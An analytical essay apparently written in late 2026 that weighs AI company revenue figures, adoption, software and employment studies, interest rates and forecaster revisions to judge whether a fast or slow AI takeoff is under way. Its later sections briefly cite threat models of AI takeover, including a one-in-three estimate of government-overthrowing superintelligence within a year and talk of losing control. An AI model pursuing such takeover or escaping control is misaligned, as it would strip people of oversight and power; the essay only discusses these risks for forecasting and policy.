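Revenue is harder to manipulate than a benchmark score, which is why Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls it his favourite benchmark. A company's "run rate" is its recent revenue scaled up to a year. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, explains that Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and monthly subscriptions by 12. One strong month can therefore raise the figure a lot. Anthropic's quarterly revenue follows standard accounting rules, but nobody outside the company has verified its run rate.

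| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | About $6.7 billion |
| Revenue, July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth between those quarters | 47% | Nearly 50% |
| Operating loss, July–September | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Run rate, September | $71 billion | About $50 billion |
| Latest run rate | $81 billion (31 October) | $50 billion (end of November) |

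Anthropic's figures come from the filing for its stock market listing. OpenAI's are less reliable, because they come from press reports of what it told investors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* reports that the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently.

In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. The quarterly results fit a lower figure. If revenue rose steadily by 50% a quarter and came to $10 billion between July and September, the run rate at the end of September would have been about $49 billion. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* also puts it near $50 billion. The higher figure may have included something else or been wrong.

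### Has revenue plateaued?

In a November 2026 Overcoming Bias post, Hanson claimed that AI companies' revenue from customers had plateaued far below the level that would justify their spending. OpenAI's revenue did plateau, at least for the autumn. According to NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check*, which cites a report in The Guardian, its run rate was about the same in November as in September, and almost 20% below its internal target. The report linked the shortfall largely to a disappointing new model, GPT-6.2.

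Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, but they explain little of the slowdown, since growth would have been only about 52% without them. Revenue hadn't plateaued, as the company's run rate rose by 14% in October.

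Growth also appears to have been weak late in that quarter. If Anthropic's revenue had risen steadily, its run rate would have reached about $82 billion by the end of September, but the company reported $71 billion. Most of the growth therefore probably came early in the quarter, and revenue may have appeared to plateau by September. Revenue rose in October but could plateau again, and Anthropic warns that growth will slow, possibly sharply.

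Todd asked earlier in the year whether growth across the industry would settle at Anthropic's pace or OpenAI's once Anthropic earned most of the revenue. The leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. That acceleration didn't last. Between the second and third quarters, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew at an annual rate of about 4.8-fold, close to the 2025 pace.

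Forecasts have been wrong in both directions. In July, Wiblin said in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that OpenAI and Anthropic were on track for a combined run rate above $200 billion by the end of the year. If OpenAI stays at $50 billion, Anthropic would have to grow from $81 billion to $150 billion in two months to reach that total. Investors had cut their year-end forecast for Anthropic to about $74 billion, according to PYMNTS, but its run rate passed that in October.

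Hanson's point about spending is stronger. Wiblin estimates that the industry is investing about $600 billion in 2026 and needs roughly that much revenue every year to earn a good return, because chips don't last long. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate of about $131 billion is less than a quarter of that, although other companies also earn money from these data centres. Anthropic's commitments look more manageable. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* reports that it must spend $70.7 billion of them in the year from September, which is less than its current run rate.

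Some of the revenue in the wider industry also depends on investment in AI companies. Amazon and Alphabet own large stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power, so part of their investment comes back to them as cloud revenue. Ehsan points out that this makes it hard to tell how much of the demand would exist without the investment.

### AI revenue as a share of world output

World output was $118 trillion last year, according to World Bank figures in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate is about 0.11% of that, and their third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is 0.09%. Neither figure includes the many smaller sellers or Google, whose Gemini revenue is hard to separate from the rest of its business. If these sellers together earned as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, AI revenue would be about 0.2% of world output.

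An AI company's revenue can differ from its contribution to output. When a law firm pays for Claude, the payment is a cost to the firm, and output rises only if the firm produces more or saves resources that someone else can use. Some sales are also unlikely to last. Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms, probably including other AI developers training their models on Claude's answers.

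Over the past year, the two companies' annualized revenue rose by about $89 billion, or 0.08% of world output. Even if customers gained $5 of extra output for every $1 they spent, this would have added only about 0.4 percentage points to world growth.

### Adoption is rising faster than profits

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they use AI. The share using it rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. At that pace, half of American businesses would be using AI by early 2031. Adoption often speeds up once a technology is established, so they may reach half sooner. The survey counts a firm where one employee drafts letters with a chatbot the same as a firm that has rebuilt its operations around AI.

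In McKinsey's 2026 survey, the share of companies with revenue above $1 billion that were expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year. But the share of companies reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37%. Companies may still be paying for changes that will bring profits later. Competition could also be forcing them to pass the gains on to customers as lower prices, which would raise real output without raising profits. The survey therefore can't show that AI has had no economic effect.

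Far more people use AI than pay for it. OpenAI told investors that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). This implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users, more than a billion of whom pay nothing. GDP mostly leaves out what people gain from a free service, so part of AI's benefit will never appear in output figures.

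### From more code to more useful software

AI should have raised output in the software industry first. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang (2026) measured AI's effect at three successive stages: writing code, releasing software and attracting downloads. Most studies of coding tools measure only the first stage.

| Stage | Change with AI | If the level before AI was 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding activity | Up by as much as 180% | 280 |
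| Software releases | Up 30% | 130 |
| Downloads | No matching rise | – |

Most of the gain in writing code does not carry through to releases. In the largest case, each release now takes more than twice as much coding activity as before. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code, test it and fix whatever breaks. If these steps take as long as before, the weak-link formula implies that coding originally took only about 36% of the time behind a release. Speeding up that share 2.8 times would make the whole process 1.3 times as fast. Developers may also be writing code that never reaches a release, or longer programs that do the same job.

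The rest of the gain disappears between release and use. People have limited time to try new software, so extra releases may compete for the same users. If releases rose by 30% and total downloads stayed the same, the average release would get 23% fewer downloads.

However, downloads are an imperfect measure of value. A company may never publish a program it writes for its own staff, and a security fix can be very valuable without attracting new users. The study is good evidence that more code doesn't mean proportionately more useful software, but it doesn't prove that the extra software is worthless.

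Anthropic's average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to Mint, but METR estimates that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, but this is also a poor measure of how much more its staff produce, because the company bought far more computing power over the same period.

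### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that AI is affecting employment comes from Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They use payroll records covering millions of American workers to compare employment in occupations that are more exposed to AI, such as software development, with employment in less exposed ones, such as nursing. In an August 2026 update, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was 19% below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement of workers overall.

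The 19% is a relative gap, so it doesn't mean 19% of these workers lost their jobs. If employment rose by 5% in the comparison group and fell by 15% in the exposed one, the gap would be 19%. Such a gap can also appear without any dismissals, if employers hire fewer people as older workers leave or move up.

Economists disagree about whether AI is the cause. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back after interest rates rose in 2022, around the time ChatGPT appeared. Software development is both highly exposed to AI and sensitive to interest rates, so in a simple comparison, an effect of interest rates could look like an effect of AI. The Stanford economists partly address this by comparing workers within the same firm, which removes the effects of shocks that hit the whole firm equally. But a firm short of money may cut junior programming jobs before others, and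 that would still look like an effect of AI.

Other studies have found little change. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of Danish workers in 11 AI-exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. They found no measurable effect of chatbots on either, and ruled out average effects larger than about 1%. Yale's Budget Lab (2025) found that the mix of American occupations wasn't changing much faster than it had when computers and the internet spread. Both studies predate the coding agents of 2026, and neither directly contradicts the Stanford finding, because a loss confined to a small group of young workers could easily be too small to detect in an average.

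The gap was 13% in the first version of the Stanford study, from August 2025. If the two figures are comparable, the gap has widened as AI has improved, which fits an effect of AI better than a temporary interest-rate shock. But several years of weak hiring could also have widened the gap. The evidence for an AI effect would be stronger if firms that adopted AI agents early cut junior hiring more than similar firms that adopted them late.

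### What interest rates should show

Expectations of a takeoff could show up in financial markets before there is any effect on output. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that if investors expected explosive growth, long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would already be high. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow. Companies would also want to borrow to invest in a booming economy, so lenders could charge higher rates.

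Fear of extinction would have the same effect, since there is little point in saving for a future that may not come. A standard equation combines the two:

real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + θ × growth in consumption

Here θ measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If impatience is 1%, θ is 1 and extinction risk is zero, growth of 2% a year implies a real interest rate of 3%. Growth of 19% a year, the pace of a four-year doubling, implies a rate of 20%. A yearly extinction risk of 1% would add one percentage point to either rate.

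Investors are uncertain about a takeoff, which makes long-term rates less informative than these numbers suggest. Suppose growth will either stay at 2% or jump to 19% in ten years and remain there. With the same assumptions, a 30-year bond should pay:

| Chance of the jump | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.2% |
| 90% | 9.8% |
| 100% | 14.3% |

A 10% chance of explosive growth hardly changes the interest rate, because people value a bond mainly for how useful it would be if growth stayed normal and they didn't become rich. Low rates are strong evidence that investors don't consider explosive growth nearly certain, but weak evidence that they have dismissed it.

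In late 2025, inflation-protected 30-year US government bonds paid roughly 2.5% a year above inflation, up from about 1.5% in January 2023, when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first published their argument. Heavy government borrowing and central bank policy could explain that increase without AI. If investors confidently expected explosive growth, the rate would be far higher than 2.5%.

Markets could also be wrong. Anyone who foresees a boom could profit by borrowing at today's interest rates, but few people can borrow enough for long enough to move the market. Rates could reflect other concerns too. Workers who fear that AI will take their jobs may save more, which pushes rates down.

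The price of computing power is a more specific signal. Todd expects that if AI could do a remote worker's whole job, the price of running one AI worker would rise towards typical American office pay, about $50 an hour. At the time, an Nvidia H100 chip rented for about $2 an hour, and he estimated that it could run about ten workers with GPT-5's abilities. At $50 an hour each, they would make the chip worth up to $500 an hour.

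Computing prices have risen, but by far less than Todd's reasoning would allow. The cost of a given amount of computing power used to fall by about 30% a year. Wiblin reported in July that renting an H100, a chip from 2022, had become 50% more expensive since the use of AI agents surged in December, even though the world's supply of AI computing was tripling every year. This is good evidence that demand for AI has grown very fast, but Todd's reasoning would allow a 250-fold increase in price.

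### The distance to a four-year doubling

At 3% a year, world output grows by about 13% in four years. In a slow takeoff, it would double in the same period, from $118 trillion to $236 trillion. Even optimistic business forecasts are far lower. In its filing, Anthropic cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that AI's economic impact will total $22.5 trillion through 2031, and suggests that this is probably too low. Spread over the six years from 2026, IDC's estimate averages $3.75 trillion a year, or about 3% of current world output.

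Extrapolating AI revenue gives a much faster result. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue equals all of AI's output and keeps growing 4.8-fold a year while the rest of the economy stays the same size, world output would start its first one-year doubling around the middle of 2030. This would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, because output would have grown by only about 36% over the previous four years rather than doubling.

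Such projections depend heavily on the growth rate. In July, Wiblin calculated, as a naive extrapolation, that Anthropic's revenue would equal world output by early 2028 if it kept growing at its recent pace. At Anthropic's third-quarter pace, that would take until mid-2031. In the simple model, if combined AI revenue doubled each year, the first four-year doubling of world output would run from late 2032 to late 2036, and output would never double in a single year.

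## How forecasters and commentators judge which takeoff is under way

AI research appears to be speeding up while world output grows at its usual pace. Some well-informed people conclude that a fast takeoff is beginning, and others think no takeoff has begun. They judge this by grading old forecasts, polling experts or studying evidence from inside AI companies, and they don't all define "takeoff" the same way.

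### Grading a dated scenario

*AI 2027* made predictions specific enough to score. Its forecasters compare them with events, estimate how fast progress has been relative to the scenario, and lengthen or shorten the rest of the timetable to match. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this takeoff would happen about 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved the estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

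Individual predictions did much better or worse than the average:

| Measure | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software test | Up from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's yearly revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's head start | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

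The overall grade depends on how one weights these results. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category because they care more about what AI can do than about how many chips it uses. Their choice is reasonable, but the takeoff would begin about seven months earlier at 84% than at 65%.

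Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflects benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The speed-up of AI research, which drives the scenario, was at only 17% of the predicted level. Lifland and Kokotajlo say this is mainly because they had overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025.

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), written by an outsider that autumn, was more favourable. It found that nearly everything the scenario predicted for August had happened by the end of September, and put progress about a month behind. But the scenario was only five months old in August, so a month's delay means progress was at about 83% of the predicted pace.

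By August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70–90% of what it had predicted. It also acknowledged that, contrary to its predictions, China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort and a survey of how much the public cares about AI showed no increase.

Even a perfect grade so far would be weak evidence about whether takeoff will be fast, because the scenario's jump comes in 2027 and the years before it look much like the early years of a slow takeoff. Grading is better evidence about when powerful AI will arrive.

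### Revising the forecast

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the dates in the *AI 2027* scenario were close to Kokotajlo's median when writing began. By publication, Kokotajlo already expected events to take longer. In December 2025 he moved his estimate to "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*.

He has since moved it back. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses a milestone called the automated coder, AI so good that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The later estimates below are for a superhuman AI researcher, which is harder to build:

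| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

In August the forecasters estimated when the automated coder would arrive by extrapolating three trends: AI companies' revenue, time horizons, and how much AI speeds up coding. For the third, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would make coding 20 times as fast. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028.

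The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident, but their agreement is weak support for those dates because he had guessed the inputs to all three. Within three months, new evidence had differed from what every version of the model predicted.

The AI researcher Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, took a previous shift to later dates as vindication. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he repeats his view that the scenario is "a work of fiction, not a work of science" and says it serves as marketing for AI companies. He is right that a story this detailed is very unlikely to come true exactly, and Lifland makes the same point about the trade-off between detail and likelihood. But whether the scenario serves as marketing doesn't affect whether its dates are right. Neither revision settles what will happen,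 and if the shift to later dates had refuted the scenario, the November estimate would have reversed that refutation.

In *AI #194*, Zvi warns that people will make a similar mistake if 2027 passes without a takeoff. Suppose one forecaster gives a superhuman AI researcher a 40% chance of arriving in 2027, and a second gives it 2%. If it doesn't arrive, the odds shift towards the second forecaster by a factor of only 1.6, because both thought it probably wouldn't. If it does arrive, the odds shift towards the first by a factor of 20.

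### Asking panels

Surveying many people reduces the influence of any one person's guesses. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey that asked people to predict the year's results. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo's summary, respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the best system reached 81%. Respondents also underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half.

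Predictions of next year's scores and revenue are weak evidence about the speed of takeoff, so asking forecasters about that speed directly is better. In February, Kokotajlo expected about one year between full automation of coding and superintelligence, and Lifland expected about two. Answers to such questions depend heavily on wording. The two milestones in the 2023 survey of AI researchers sound alike, but their median dates were nearly seventy years apart.

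### Reading evidence from inside the companies

METR's November report changed more minds than any survey. METR found that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast, because METR's main estimate is 1.9 times the old pace and 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.

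In August the forecasters judged AI's contribution to be well behind *AI 2027*, but a later estimate put it five months ahead. In the most aggressive version of their model, a speed-up this large by November had less than a 4% chance. All of the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

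To make the new forecast, Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their model that matched the 1.7 figure, and half of those runs produced a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. These extrapolations deserve more trust here because the model had just produced a large error, and the runs that were kept had been very unlikely under the model.

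The revision also depends heavily on METR's central estimate. At the low end of METR's range, AI would have sped up progress by a factor of only about 1.24, within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year.

Ajeya Cotra of METR compared her colleagues' report with Anthropic's safety policy. In a comment Zvi quotes, she says Anthropic seems to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". This doesn't necessarily mean a fast takeoff is under way, since a company could double its pace without speeding up any further.

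Zvi was not surprised. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 with its Opus 5.5 model, so he thinks anyone who made a large revision in November should have made much of it earlier. He also thinks some people have overreacted. On his blog, thezvi, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

Others draw the opposite conclusion from company data. Noahpinion summarises arguments by the writers Ramez Naam and Theo Jaffee, who point to OpenAI data showing that AI can automate only short stretches of research. This is compatible with METR's result, because METR learned that Anthropic's acceleration came mainly from AI assisting people rather than working alone, and an assistant can speed up a project that it couldn't finish by itself.

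Forecasters and commentators disagree about how soon AI will go from assisting workers to replacing them. Wiblin reports METR's rule of thumb that, among tasks a model completes half the time on average, it always succeeds at about a third, sometimes succeeds at another third, and never succeeds at the rest. A company can rerun the model on tasks where it sometimes succeeds, but it still needs people for those where it never does. Wiblin adds that someone who already knew the software might finish some of METR's tasks in a tenth of the time taken by the newcomers METR hired, which would make AI's time horizons look less impressive.

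### Has takeoff already started?

In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started". He acknowledged that robots weren't yet walking the streets and that people still died of disease, so he was evidently judging by AI's progress rather than its effects.

Participants in an online debate disagree about whether takeoff could have begun without a visible change in world output. One argues that it can't have begun in Christiano's sense, because AI has had no discernible effect on output, let alone caused an unusual doubling. Another replies that AI has developed unevenly, so that systems short of AGI can already do things people once assumed would require it, and are speeding up programming and mathematics. This participant thinks takeoff has begun, but under conditions the older theories didn't cover.

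The sceptic answers that Christiano did anticipate the conditions that matter. He expected merely very powerful AI to produce growth of perhaps 50% a year, probably years before incredibly powerful AI arrived. If takeoff has begun without such growth, it is closer to what he called fast. That seems right if the most powerful systems arrive within a year or two, but there is still time for a slow takeoff if they take ten years.

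Christiano's recent warnings make the short timetable harder to dismiss. According to thezvi, he sees a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if there is no slowdown.

### How the same facts support different verdicts

Two people can agree on all the facts and still draw different conclusions about takeoff. In this invented example, both begin by thinking fast and slow takeoff equally likely. They then learn that AI research has sped up while output has stayed flat. They agree that this combination had a 60% chance of appearing by now in a fast takeoff, but disagree about its chance in a slow one:

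| Assumption about slow takeoff | Chance of these facts if takeoff is fast | Chance if takeoff is slow | New belief in fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output should already be rising unusually fast | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.3) = 67% |
| Output can lag behind research for a few years | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.5) = 55% |

Someone who allows for a lag between better AI and more business output should barely change their mind. Evidence on how long that lag lasts would resolve this disagreement, but more AI progress wouldn't.

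The example also leaves out the gradual-diffusion view, under which flat output is unsurprising. Suppose all three views start at one third, and the facts also have a 60% chance under the gradual view. With the first row's figures, belief in a fast takeoff rises only to 40%, as does belief in the gradual view, while belief in a slow takeoff falls to 20%.

Counting the same evidence twice has the opposite effect. If the person in the first row treated METR's report and Anthropic's estimate as independent confirmations, their belief in a fast takeoff would rise to 80%. Both sources rely heavily on Anthropic's test scores, so the second should add little to the first.

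### Facts and definitions

Some of these disputes would disappear if people defined their terms:

| Dispute | Mainly about | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Has takeoff started? | Definitions | Specifying whether takeoff means better AI or a changed world |
| Will AGI arrive in this decade or much later? | Both | Asking every forecaster about the same list of tasks |
| Is *AI 2027* on track? | Both | Agreeing beforehand how much each prediction counts |
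| How much has AI sped up AI research? | Facts | Publishing the data that Anthropic removed and studying other companies |
| How long will output lag behind AI's abilities? | Facts | Tracking productivity in businesses that adopted AI early |

thezvi lists several events that people mean when they give a "timeline", including AI taking over AI research, the point of no return and human extinction. Even "losing control" is ambiguous. An OpenAI employee he quotes complains that some people use it as a euphemism for extinction and others for a gradual loss of influence. Two forecasters could therefore give the same date and expect very different futures.

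### Does the distinction matter for policy?

Smith, of Noahpinion, doubts that governments gain much by working out whether an intelligence explosion is coming. If one is possible, he thinks it will happen. Halving the pace of AI progress might delay it from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and he doubts that anyone could arrange one. Even without an explosion, he thinks steady progress will make AI superhuman in most fields fairly soon, so the dangers may be much the same.

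His argument undervalues delay. Lifland and colleagues want a pause because they think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe, and because China could probably steal the method for training one. Christiano wants a pause until security and safety research have caught up. Two extra years could make theft much harder, even though they might not be enough to solve the safety problem.

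The speed of takeoff also affects how long governments can wait for proof. In a slow takeoff, they would see extraordinary growth before the most dangerous systems arrived, but in a fast one they would have to act on evidence like METR's, much of which they can't currently check. Zvi suggests making plans that would work whether the decisive events come in 2027 or the world still looks mostly normal in 2029.
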